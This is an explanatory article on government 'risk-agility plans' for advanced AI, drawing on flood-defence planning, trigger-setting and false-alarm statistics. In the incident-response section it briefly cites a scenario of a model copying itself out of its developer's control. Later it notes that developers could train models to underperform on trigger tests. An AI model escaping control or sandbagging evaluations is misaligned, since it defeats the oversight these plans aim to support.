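# Risk-agility plans for advanced AI: deciding in advance how to respond to new evidence

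## What is a risk-agility plan, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A risk-agility plan is a government's published plan for changing its AI policy quickly when evidence about risk changes. It sets out in advance how officials will notice the change, who will decide how to respond, and which measures they can take. These plans concern advanced general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of tasks and whose abilities are still growing.

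Chris Leong proposed the name "risk-agility plan" in a short internet forum post in May 2026. The methods such a plan would use are older and come largely from water management, transport and defence, where planners commit money for decades without knowing what future conditions will be.

### Too early and too late

It is hard for governments to know when to regulate advanced AI. If they act early, they have to rely on projections of what the systems will be able to do, which may be wrong. Waiting would give them better evidence, but some of that evidence may be harm that has already happened, and the dangerous capability may have spread by then. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), copies stay in circulation even if a later law bans them.

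The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Both halves of the dilemma have precedents. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which the United States tried to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. An obsolete law does more damage when it is hard to replace, and Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes tend to persist and that changing course later is difficult and costly. Forecasters have also underestimated how much a technology would grow.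 For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year. The difficulty of prediction is therefore an argument against early rules and equally against confidence that no rules will be necessary.

Responding late causes problems even when no disaster occurs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the internet's foundations, where early technical decisions persisted even though risks emerged from them. Undoing such decisions is harder than steering them early would have been. Governments also need time to prepare. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will not be ready to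 act until years later.

The timing is unusually hard to judge for AI. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the OECD has drawn up scenarios ranging from a plateau in AI progress to continued acceleration, and finds that current evidence cannot rule out any of them.

### Wait, restrict or prepare

One response is to wait for evidence and hold regulation to a high standard of proof. Its defenders can point to laws like the one on home taping, and some of them would leave the matter to existing law and voluntary standards permanently. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard leads to the systematic neglect of certain risks, and that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. That history does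 not show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling. Casper and his co-authors value evidence highly themselves, and they conclude that the first rules should be ones that produce more of it.

A government can instead restrict AI now, as a precaution. In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might endanger the public until its proponents prove it safe. The European Union uses a milder form, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of failing to regulate. The argument for precaution is strongest when the possible harm is extinction, since even a small chance of an unlimited loss seems to outweigh a large but finite benefit. Winter and Bullock respond that restriction can also kill people. They argue that overregulation of nuclear power left countries burning dirtier fuels, and that the resulting air pollution probably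 killed hundreds of thousands of people. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the total risk if research continued elsewhere.

The remaining option is to prepare now to act later. Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" is one version, and the call by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) for "policy agility" is another. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes most government preparation as "predict-then-act", in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, which was the defining feature of COVID-19. Novel risks may not be ranked at all, because the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging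 risks more than two years away. Preparing now to act later involves changing to "monitor-and-adapt", in which officials build abilities that are useful across many futures and watch for signs of which future is arriving.

Mengesha and colleagues also offer some early evidence that governments need to prepare before a crisis. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a library of scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in the time the scenario allowed unless it had prepared beforehand. The research team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings per capability, and treats the results as tentative. But the finding is consistent with Winter and Bullock, who allow years for building institutions.

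A risk-agility plan is an example of this third approach. It can be combined with the other two, since a government can restrict one practice today, wait for evidence on another, and write down what would change its position on either.

### The proposal of May 2026

Leong published "AI Risk Agility Plans v0.1" on 3 May 2026. It is a few paragraphs long, and he described it as a quick write-up to get the idea out. He complains that many governments say in their policy documents that they want to be agile, which is easy to say, while a government that means it has to design mechanisms. Leong declines to say which mechanisms, because he thinks most of the benefit comes from officials working the problem out for themselves. He instead lists properties that any risk-agility plan should have. Each is meant to prevent a particular failure, though he does not always say which.

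Planners should use the current rate of progress in AI capabilities to work out how fast the government needs to be able to respond. Otherwise, the plan will move at the civil service's usual pace. Suppose that systems can go from harmless to worrying in some field within six months, and that a new law takes eighteen. A plan whose only response is a new law would then be too slow from the start, however good its monitoring.

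A government that responds quickly to new evidence may change course too often, which Leong calls "thrashing around". It might tighten its rules after one alarming test, loosen them when a second test gives a different result, and tighten them again after a newspaper story. Developers could not comply with rules that changed so often, and people would soon stop taking new changes seriously. Leong wants the plan to guard against this but does not say how. It is difficult to prevent because a government that reacts faster will also react to noise more often.

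He wants the government to publish the plan and an account of how officials arrived at it. The account may come later, so that writing it does not delay the plan. Publication makes it harder for a ministry to quietly drop the plan, and it lets outsiders check the assumptions, above all the assumed rate of progress, on which the required speed depends.

The plan should be reviewed on a fixed cycle to check whether it seems to be working. Because events may make a review necessary before the next one is due, Leong also asks for a way to bring a review forward, and for some thought beforehand about the circumstances that would justify it. This is the closest he comes to a trigger, and it would start a review of the plan, not a restriction on AI.

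The people running the project need independence to protect them from political pressure to pretend things are going better than they are. A minister who has announced a plan has a strong incentive to report that it is succeeding. Leong adds that the project should try to be apolitical, which would presumably also help it outlast a change of government.

Finally, a publicly named person should be in charge of the whole plan, so that it is clear who is responsible for its success or failure. AI policy tends to be spread across several departments, and each can assume that another is watching. This requirement is in some tension with the previous one, independence, because an official who answers to ministers is exposed to the pressure that independence is supposed to keep out, while one who does not may lack the authority to make departments act. Leong does not say where in government this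 person should sit.

He thinks good effects are likely but not guaranteed. He also cautions that people who already know what they want governments to do, such as pause AI development, may see such a plan as a distraction or an excuse for delay. His last caveat is that if very powerful AI is close, there may be too little time for the plan to do much good.

Leong thinks the idea could be an easy win and that it holds up well across different scenarios and worldviews, but his short post gives no evidence for either claim. The list is most useful for checking a plan that somebody else has written. It contains no triggers, indicators to watch, legal powers or responses, so a government could satisfy every item and still not know what to do after a bad test result.

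### Signposts, triggers and a river

The missing link between an observed development and a prepared action has come from two sources. The older is adaptive planning, which Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe in connection with the Delta Programme, under which the Netherlands plans its water defences for an uncertain climate. Planners take the steps that are worth taking now, set out options for later, and watch for changes that call for a new decision. The other source is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified measure if an AI system shows a specified capability or a specified event occurs. Mengesha and colleagues note that its proponents first had states in mind, although so far it is mainly AI companies that have adopted such commitments, voluntarily. These commitments are attractive because they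 settle who will act and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

A flood warning is the easiest way to learn the vocabulary. Suppose a riverside town has an embankment that holds back water up to 5 metres, and a gauge under the bridge.

The gauge reading is a *signpost*, an indicator people watch to see whether the present policy still works. Above 5 metres, the embankment no longer keeps the town dry. That is the *tipping point*, the conditions under which the present policy no longer meets its aim. The town also owns temporary barriers, which have a *lead time* of six hours, the time from deciding to put them up until a crew has them in place.

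In a bad storm the river rises by 20 centimetres an hour, so it will climb 1.2 metres while the crew is at work. The mayor must therefore send the crew out before the gauge passes 3.8 metres. That is the *decision point*, the latest moment at which a decision can still take effect before the tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues call it a decision node and find it in the same way, by reasoning backwards from the tipping point and allowing for the lead time. A prudent town sends the crew out at 3.5 metres, which leaves an hour and a half to spare. That reading is the *trigger*, the value of a signpost at which a planned response starts. A trigger can also be an event, such as the failure of a dam upstream. Clearing the drains every autumn is a *low-regret action*, a step worth taking now because it helps in most futures and has little downside in the rest.

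Suppose storms get worse and the river rises by 30 centimetres an hour. The crew's six-hour job then requires 1.8 metres of warning, so the decision point drops to 3.2 metres. A trigger at 3.5 metres leaves only five hours, and the town floods even though the gauge works and the crew turns out promptly. The town could have lowered the trigger, or cut the lead time by storing the barriers beside the river. Leong's first requirement rests on the same arithmetic, because a response time that was adequate at one rate of AI progress can be too slow at a higher one.

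The same reasoning applies to changes that take decades. Auckland Council uses adaptive planning for its coast. It explains that as the sea rises, floods will eventually become frequent enough to exceed an agreed trigger. The council then adopts additional or different measures before the sea reaches the threshold at which damage occurs.

Haasnoot and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Retrospective monitoring is for checking whether people carried out the planned actions and whether the actions worked. Leong's regular review is largely of this kind. Anticipatory monitoring is for judging when the next action should start and whether it is still the right one. Triggers add this second kind to Leong's list, and a government needs it to act before the tipping point.

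The method is harder to apply to AI than to the river because the risk is harder to measure. Everyone in the town can read the river gauge, and an engineer can measure the height of the embankment. AI risk has no single gauge, nobody knows exactly where the tipping points lie, and many governments do not yet collect the data they would need. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements in areas such as reporting incidents and near misses.

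### Agile software and incident response

A risk-agility plan is easy to confuse with agile software development, in which programmers work in short cycles, release something at the end of each, and revise it based on what users say. That method suits products that a team can change cheaply and often. Laws and licences can't be changed so cheaply or often, and people who have built a business or a safety case around a rule lose something each time it changes. A risk-agility plan may leave a policy unchanged for years, but it must allow fast changes on the few occasions that call for them. This depends more on preparation than on constant revision.

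Incident response begins once damage is under way. A response team finds the cause of the failure or break-in, limits the spread and restores service. Mengesha and colleagues list incident-response plans as one kind of government preparation, alongside testing by AI safety institutes and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. In the riverside town, incident response is the fire brigade pumping out cellars. A risk-agility plan applies earlier, while the water is rising but the streets are still dry, and it also covers whether the town still has the right embankment.

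An incident can still trigger a risk-agility plan, which then has to work alongside incident response. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers for stepping up their safety requirements, but finds no explicit triggers or response protocols for cases that cut across the companies' categories of risk. One of its examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control and then fails to improve itself further. A government would need an incident team to find the copies and shut them down. It would also need to have decided beforehand whether such an escape is a reason to change the rules for every other developer.

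## How does such a plan lead from an observation to an action?

The mayor of the riverside town had one kind of barrier and one decision to make, but a government that plans for decades usually has several possible measures. Each will be enough for a different length of time, and choosing one now can rule out another later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposed a method for ordering these measures. A pathway is a sequence of measures in which each one takes over when the one before it can no longer meet the aim. Planners draw the alternative pathways on a chart that looks like a metro map, where the lines are measures and the stations are points at which a government can change from one measure to another. The lines run through time, so the government can't return to an earlier station.

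### Seven steps along an invented river

The method has seven steps. Its developers illustrate it with the Waas, an imaginary river that cargo ships cannot use when the water is low.

1. Planners describe the system, turn the aim into an indicator with a target, and list the main uncertainties. On the Waas, low water should stop ships for less than 2% of the year, or about seven days. The main uncertainty is how climate change will alter rainfall.
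2. They look for the tipping points of the present policy by testing it against many possible futures. For the Waas there are thirty, made by running three climate scenarios with ten simulated weather records each. Low water already stops ships for 29 days in an average year, so the present policy fails almost immediately in every scenario.
3. They list the possible measures and estimate how long each would be enough. Medium-sized ships would help only briefly. Small-scale dredging would last much longer, though less so if the climate changes a lot. Small ships or large-scale dredging would be enough for a hundred years in all thirty futures.
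4. They join the measures into pathways and compare the costs, the side effects and the choices that each pathway closes off.
5. They choose first actions and later options, and decide which signposts to watch and which triggers will start the later options. On the Waas they begin with small-scale dredging. They also look for places to put the dredged soil.
6. They carry out the first actions, along with any preparations that keep the later options available.
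7. They monitor the signposts. When one reaches its trigger, the next measure may begin, but the response may also be more research or a review of the whole plan.

The Waas planners do not start with large-scale dredging, even though it would meet the target for a century. Starting with it would mean digging more than is currently needed and losing flexibility for no immediate gain. They can switch to it later if the summers turn out dry.

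### Conditions before dates

In the second step, planners ask under what conditions the present policy will fail, and then estimate when it will. Dutch planners adopted this order because new national climate scenarios came out in 2006 and every strategy built on the old ones needed updating.

An engineer who says a dike will be adequate until the sea has risen by a metre does not have to revise that judgment when the forecast changes, as they might if they had said it would be adequate until 2080. Scenarios are still useful for estimating when the sea will have risen that far, and a range of dates is often good enough for deciding what to prepare.

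This order helps when experts disagree about timing, as they do about AI. Two officials whose forecasts for a dangerous ability differ by five years can still agree that the present rules would be inadequate for it, and so agree on what to watch for. They still have to consider how soon it could arrive, because the response has to fit into the time that remains.

### Working backwards to the signal

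As in the riverside town, the decision point comes one lead time before the tipping point. The signal has to arrive even earlier, because officials need time to check it, compare the options and agree.

One tipping point can have several decision points, because possible responses have different lead times. Haasnoot and colleagues, in their 2018 work on monitoring for the Dutch Delta Programme, add that the lead time depends on what is already in place. A measure that builds on existing works can start later than one that requires clearing them away. A government that misses a decision point can still act, but it will fall short of its aim until the new measure takes effect.

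Haasnoot and colleagues also distinguish weak signals, which suggest that a tipping point may be approaching, from strong signals, which indicate that it is likely. A weak signal can justify cheap steps such as further study. When signs emerged that the sea might rise faster than the Delta Programme had assumed, the programme investigated the consequences and left its schedule unchanged.

The harm a policy is meant to prevent can be too rare to serve as an early signal. Decades can pass without enough serious floods to show whether they are becoming more common. Haasnoot and colleagues call flood damage a performance signpost, a measure of how well the policy is working, and sea level an environment signpost, a measure of the outside conditions the policy has to cope with. Sea level can give an earlier signal because it is closer to the cause and fewer other things affect it. For similar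 reasons, the Delta Programme's list of signposts includes average summer river flow as well as extreme flows, and global sea level as well as the level expected on the Dutch coast.

Damage figures may persuade people more easily than early signals, because they concern what officials are responsible for. An early signal is of little use if nobody with authority believes it, so Haasnoot and colleagues want signposts to be convincing and tied to the institutions that must act, as well as measurable, timely and reliable. They suggest watching a mixture of early signals and damage figures.

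Someone also has to do the monitoring. The Delta Programme gave this job to a Signal Group of ten experts from research institutes, while a separate group does the retrospective monitoring. In *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) argue that a monitoring plan must settle who watches what, when and for whom. They add that technical and political signposts need different people to interpret them. For example, a hydrologist can say whether a river's flow has changed, but has no special authority on whether the public will accept more flooding.

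### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used this kind of planning for more than a decade in Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect the city and the estuary from tidal floods until the end of the century. The most important structure is the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London that close against storm tides.

The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) argues against doing everything at once. The agency, which oversees tidal flood defence in England, judged that one huge investment to last the century would be expensive, would damage the environment, and might leave London with a "white elephant" if the water rose more slowly than predicted. It chose to improve the existing defences first and keep four kinds of long-term option open: improving the existing system further, setting aside land to store flood water, building a new barrier, or having a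 barrier with locks that could stay closed for much of the time.

The planners' central case was a 90-centimetre rise in extreme water levels by 2100, and they also tested their options against a rise of 2.7 metres. They tied the steps of the first pathway to centimetres of rise before adding dates. A rise of 20 to 30 centimetres would require raising some of the smaller defences. At 60 to 70 centimetres, operators could rotate the barrier's gates further than normal, and at 80 to 90 the barrier would need improvement. Under the climate guidance of the time, a major new arrangement had to be working by 2070. Building it would take about twenty years, so the agency set 2050 as the deadline for choosing. Waiting had little downside, because improving the existing system and building a new barrier required the same works until 2070.

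The agency chose ten indicators. Several are physical, such as mean sea level, the height of storm tides, river flows, erosion and the condition of the walls. Others cover barrier closures, wildlife habitat, building on the flood plain, land-use planning, and public and institutional attitudes to flood risk. The agency checks the indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten, with an earlier review if an indicator changes sharply.

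The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring report for the first full revision, shows why the choice of signpost matters. At Southend-on-Sea, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. Barrier closures showed no statistically significant increase. They vary widely with the weather and long tidal cycles: most years had five or fewer, but 2013–14 had fifty. Fifty is also the highest yearly average the agency considers manageable, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. An official who watched only closures would have seen an alarming year in 2014 and then no trend, and would have missed the faster sea-level rise recorded by the tide gauge.

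The Environment Agency published the revised plan in April 2023. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed, including two of the main deadlines.

| Task | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option | 2050 | 2040 |
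| Have the long-term option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The two deadlines moved for different reasons. The upstream deadline moved because the tipping point had come closer. The monitoring report had warned that this might happen, because the agency was using a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of present high tides. The walls would have to reach the same height as before, but sooner.

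The tipping point for the long-term option stayed at 2070, but the agency brought the decision forward to allow enough time for planning and approval before construction. This means its working estimate of the lead time had grown from twenty years to thirty, which better measurements of the sea would not have revealed. A government therefore needs to review how long its own responses take, as well as the danger it is watching.

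A decision point is also much less useful if the government reaches it without the land or the funds to act. The review found that the costs and benefits of the options were now closer together, so the Environment Agency kept them all. Its current guidance, *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, divides them into seven variants. Until the agency chooses, it will need rights to land for all of them, in an area where demand for land is very high. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion. The estimate has risen by around 50% since 2012, partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected. In a letter to the environment secretary, the TE2100 Advisory Group asked for the plan to have legal standing in spatial planning and a long-term source of money.

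The Thames case is good evidence that a public body can revise its deadlines in response to monitoring, without waiting for a flood. It is weaker evidence that governments will act when the time comes, because the most expensive decision is not due until 2040. Evidence from elsewhere was also thin in 2018, when Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues cited a finding that very little research had evaluated how useful such pathways are to their users.

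### An illustrative plan for AI

The following plan is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a government relies on voluntary testing, in which AI developers choose whether to let a public testing institute examine their new models before release. The government wants no available model to give novices (people without scientific training) serious help with making a biological weapon. Officials do not know how fast models will improve or whether every developer will keep cooperating.

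Voluntary testing reaches its tipping point when a developer could release a model that gives such help, because from then on one uncooperative developer is enough to defeat the policy. Before then, a developer that skips the tests does little harm.

The institute's signpost is how well novices score, from 0 to 100, on harmless practice tasks when a model helps them. Attacks would be a poor signpost because they are extremely rare and a single one could be a catastrophe. Novices with only a search engine score 10, and officials judge that a score of 60 would mean the model had provided serious help.

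The first actions are to build the test, pay for the institute's staff and prepare a legal order for compulsory testing. The government also requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which is a low-regret action because it would hinder even an attacker who had never used AI. The main later option is compulsory testing, under which a developer may release a model only after it passes. Testing would be enough until somebody stole a dangerous model or a developer abroad released one. The next options are therefore security rules to prevent theft and, if a dangerous model becomes available anyway, a large expansion of disease detection and medical stockpiles.

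The trigger for compulsory testing comes from working backwards. Suppose that the best models gain 2 points a month. The order takes six months to come into effect, so the decision point is 12 points below the tipping point, at 48. Testing a model on enough volunteers takes three months, and ministers need another month to decide. Models gain a further 8 points in that time, which puts the trigger at 40. In general:

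trigger = tipping point − monthly gain × (months to measure + months to decide + lead time in months)

This is the highest trigger that could work, with no margin for error. The result depends heavily on the pace of progress and on how much the government has prepared.

| Monthly gain | Lead time | Decision point | Highest workable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 months | 48 | 40 |
| 4 points | 6 months | 36 | 20 |
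| 2 points | 2 months | 56 | 48 |
| 4 points | 2 months | 52 | 36 |

If progress doubles and the lead time stays at six months, the trigger falls to 20, only 10 points above a search engine. The government would then have to impose compulsory testing when models were still barely useful to an attacker. If the order were already drafted and the inspectors already hired, the lead time might fall to two months and the trigger could rise to 36, which would let the government wait for stronger evidence before restricting anyone.

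The head of the testing institute is responsible for the signpost and must test every leading model and report any score of 40 or more to the technology minister. The minister then has one month to start compulsory testing or publish the reasons for refusing. Every three months, the institute recalculates the trigger using the latest rate of progress and estimate of the lead time.

The plan should also have an event trigger. It would treat a leading developer's withdrawal from voluntary testing as a reason to start compulsory testing, whatever the last score was. The institute can measure only the models that developers give it, so after a withdrawal it could no longer measure the risk properly, just when the voluntary policy is starting to fail.

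### Where the river is a poor guide

The steady gain of 2 points a month is the least realistic part of the illustration. Sea level is hard to predict too, and the high case for the Thames was three times the central one. But scientists have physical models of how warming raises the sea, and it rises slowly enough for monitoring to correct a bad forecast. At its average rate since 1990, the sea at Southend would rise by about 11 centimetres in the thirty years now set aside for a new barrier. It will probably rise faster, but the planners will still have many years of readings before they must choose.

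There is no comparable physical model of AI capability, which can change a great deal within a single lead time. Nobody can calculate from a new system's design how much it will help a novice in a laboratory. The developers of the pathways method recommend it for cases where measures take effect quickly compared with the rate of change, and where a trend gives warning. A government that needs eighteen months to pass a law on AI may not meet the first condition.

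Triggers can change the behavior of the people they apply to. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for replacement parts above a certain cost. Maintenance staff ordered the parts in smaller lots to avoid the paperwork. Similarly, a developer that knows what score on a set of tasks will bring compulsory testing has a reason to train its model to do badly on those tasks, whether or not that makes the model safer.

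Capability may also jump, because developers release models one at a time. Haasnoot and colleagues note that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal. If the best model scores 38 and its successor scores 63, the institute never sees a score between the trigger and the tipping point. Lowering the trigger would help only if officials knew how large the next jump could be. Testing each model before its release is more dependable, because the institute can then find the jump before the model is in use outside the developer. But the government can be sure of seeing every model, and of being able to hold back a dangerous one, only if compulsory testing is already in force. The more likely large jumps are, the stronger the case for making compulsory testing a first action instead of a later option.

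## Where should a trigger be set?

The testing institute's calculation gave the highest trigger that could work, but it treated every score as exact. In practice, a harmless model can score high by chance, and a dangerous one can score low. A government worried about missing a dangerous model can lower its trigger, but it will then act needlessly more often.

Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, propose a way to measure this trade-off before a plan takes effect. They note that planners rarely test a monitoring system at that stage, although the whole plan depends on it.

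### False alarms and missed alarms

A *false alarm* is a trigger that fires when no action is necessary. A *missed alarm* is a trigger that fails to fire when action is necessary. If S is the reading of the signpost, T is the trigger and P stands for probability, the two error rates are:

false-alarm rate = P(S ≥ T) under present conditions

missed-alarm rate = P(S < T) at the tipping point

Noise can push a reading over the trigger when nothing has changed, causing a false alarm, or it can hide a real change, so that the trigger misses it. Setting the trigger higher makes false alarms less likely and missed changes more likely.

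Planners calculate both error rates for every possible trigger. If the signpost is good, a range of triggers keeps both rates low. If it is poor, the readings at the tipping point look much like today's, and moving the trigger lowers one rate only by raising the other.

Planners then multiply the false-alarm rate by the loss from acting needlessly, and the missed-alarm rate by the loss from failing to act. The best trigger has the lowest total. Planners can compare that total with the loss from acting before any reading to see how much the monitoring is worth.

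Past records show how a signpost varies under present conditions. Planners have no records from a future tipping point, so they have to model what the readings would look like there, and their estimate of the missed-alarm rate is only as accurate as that model.

If a measure has a long lead time, planners should calculate the missed-alarm rate at the decision point instead of at the tipping point. Readings at the decision point will be closer to today's, so a change will be harder to detect.

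### The Afsluitdijk

Raso and colleagues try the method on the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam that separates the Wadden Sea from Lake IJssel in the Netherlands. National rules require a protection level of 1 in 10,000 years. An official assessment found that the dam fell short, so it is due for renovation.

The plan is to renovate the dam and then decide, around 2050, whether to change it again. If the expected frequency of failure has risen to once in 5,000 years, engineers will raise the dam. If it has fallen to once in 12,000 years, they can remove part of the outer core and use the space for nature and recreation. The dam could reach a tipping point if the sea rises faster or slower than expected, or if storm surges become stronger or weaker.

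The obvious signpost is the average rate of sea-level rise over ten years at Den Oever, the nearest gauge. It detects a faster rise with very little uncertainty, but it is almost useless for detecting a change in storms. The second candidate is the highest water level of each year, averaged over twenty years. It responds to changes in both the sea and the storms, and for the decision to raise the dam, a range of triggers keeps both error rates low.

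Raising the dam needlessly would cost €380 million. A missed alarm would cost €320 million in extra expected damage, because the dam would be twice as likely to fail. The total cost of these errors is lowest when the trigger is set between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on whether the sea or the storms have changed.

The same signpost doesn't work for the other decision. No trigger can reliably detect a fall in risk to 1 in 12,000 years, probably because that level is so close to the present standard. Raso and colleagues therefore add readings from four neighbouring gauges, adjusted to local conditions. The extra readings make a workable trigger possible, but a noticeable risk of error remains.

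The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The calculation treats the five gauges as independent, but one storm can raise the water at all of them. It also covers only economic costs, and it allows storm surges to become stronger but not more variable. Raso and colleagues acknowledge the method still needs testing on more complicated cases.

Still, the case shows why a government should check whether its signposts are adequate for each decision separately. The yearly maximum was strong enough evidence for adding protection but not for removing it.

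### An invented example

At the Afsluitdijk, a missed alarm and a false alarm do about the same amount of harm. With advanced AI, a missed alarm could do far more harm than a false one, which changes where the trigger should be set.

The numbers in this example are invented and separate from those of the novice test described earlier. A government has one test score for a dangerous skill. Scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall within 10 points of the mean. The mean is 40 if all is well and 70 at the tipping point, and officials think the two cases are equally likely. Acting needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and failing to act when needed does 20. For simplicity, the measure takes effect immediately.

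expected cost = ½ × false-alarm rate × 1 + ½ × missed-alarm rate × 20

| Policy | False alarms | Missed alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Trigger at 40 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.26 |
| Trigger at 45 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.22 |
| Trigger at 50 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.31 |
| Trigger at 55 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.70 |
| Trigger at 60 | 2.3% | 16% | 1.60 |
| Never act | 0% | 100% | 10.00 |

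The best trigger is 45, even though nearly a third of harmless models would set it off. A trigger at 55, halfway between the two means, makes the two kinds of error equally likely, but it has a higher expected loss than ignoring the test and acting at once.

A scientist might prefer to limit false alarms to 5%, the customary standard for claiming that something has changed. That would put the trigger at about 56 and the expected cost at 0.90. Raso and colleagues explain that this standard places the burden of proof on whoever claims a change. It limits false alarms but ignores missed changes, so it is a poor standard for policy decisions where failing to act can do as much harm as acting needlessly.

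When the noise is the same in both conditions, there is a formula for the best trigger:

best trigger = midpoint − (standard deviation² ÷ gap between the means) × ln(cost ratio × odds)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the cost ratio is 20, and the odds that the tipping point has arrived are 1 to 1. The best trigger is therefore 55 − (100 ÷ 30) × 3.0, or 45. If officials thought the chance was only 10%, the best trigger would rise to about 52. Its expected cost would be about 0.18, compared with 0.90 for acting at once. Monitoring is therefore worth more when danger is possible but unlikely, because acting at once would then usually be a waste.

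These results depend on knowing what a dangerous model would score. Suppose the true mean score at the tipping point were 60 and officials kept their trigger at 45. They would miss 6.7% of dangerous models instead of 0.6%, and the expected loss would rise to 0.82, again worse than acting at once. A government unsure of the mean should try several plausible values before settling on a trigger.

### When no trigger is good enough

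Now suppose the test is noisier, with a standard deviation of 20. The best trigger falls to 15, far below the average score of a harmless model, and 89% of harmless models set it off. The expected loss is 0.48, compared with 0.50 for acting at once. Waiting for the test therefore gains only 0.02, which the expense of running it could easily use up. Keeping the old trigger of 45 would be much worse, with an expected loss of 1.26.

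When no trigger keeps both errors tolerable, a fixed precaution is better than an adaptive plan. In this example, that means adopting the measure now, whatever the next score is. Raso and colleagues similarly conclude that if monitoring can't detect a policy pathway's tipping point in time, it may be preferable to choose actions that don't depend on detecting it. Haasnoot and colleagues also accept that waiting for a signal is sometimes too risky, as with flood protection that takes a long time to build and would have large consequences if it came late.

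Improving the signpost is a sensible first step. Averaging four independent readings would halve the noise, bringing the standard deviation back to 10 and the expected loss back to 0.22. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from one reading to the next. If all four tests share a flaw, such as tasks that are easier than real ones, the average will have it too.

Taking more readings from a signpost will also not reveal a danger that the signpost does not cover. The sea-level signpost at the Afsluitdijk, for example, did not cover storms. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019), a companion paper by Raso and his colleagues, therefore proposes completeness as a criterion for monitoring, along with relevance, observability and parsimony.

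Good physical data may not solve the problem either. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, used records from six tide gauges in New Zealand. Their tipping point was a decade with five storm tides of a height that now has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Their trigger was a decade with five storm tides of a lower height, which now has a 5% chance of occurring in any year. In their median projection, the trigger decade starts in 2043 and the tipping-point decade in 2054.

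The eleven-year warning is uncertain because the ranges around those dates overlap. Stephens and colleagues had only medium confidence that the trigger would come first. They concluded that it is hard to choose a trigger that is sure to come before the tipping point without risking one that comes decades too early. They recommend also watching social and economic signals, such as whether insurers have stopped offering cover.

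They also found that triggers chosen for one place work poorly in others. When they applied the New Zealand values to Zanzibar and to Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, where tides matter more than storms, the early signals were already occurring. A government that copies a trigger from another country should therefore recalculate both error rates for its own conditions.

### Who bears each error

The cost ratio of 20 determined much of the result, but no test can establish what the ratio should be. People who are harmed by different errors will choose different ratios. A needless restriction affects developers and their customers, who notice it immediately, whereas a missed alarm may harm people who never used the system, including some in other countries.

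Moving the trigger shifts burdens from one group to another, so Raso and colleagues call the choice of trigger "partially a political issue." They suggest listing the consequences for each group separately before anyone settles on a value. They treat the choice of signpost as more of a technical question, because a better signpost can reduce both errors at once.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how bad a missed alarm must be, relative to a false one, for a proposed trigger to be the best choice. With a standard deviation of 10 and equal odds, a trigger at 55 is best only for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad. A trigger at 50 implies that a missed alarm is about 4.5 times as bad as a false one, and a trigger at 40 implies that it is 90 times as bad. A minister who defends 55 as the neutral choice is therefore making a strong claim, that the two errors are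 equally bad. Publishing the implied ratio beside the trigger would let people dispute that claim directly.

### Thrashing

So far the government has taken only one reading, but a real monitoring system takes readings repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of statistical methods for detecting a change as data arrive, therefore measures false alarms by the average time until the first one. If the models stayed harmless and were tested every three months, a trigger at 45 would produce its first false alarm after about ten months on average. A trigger at 55 would take nearly four years.

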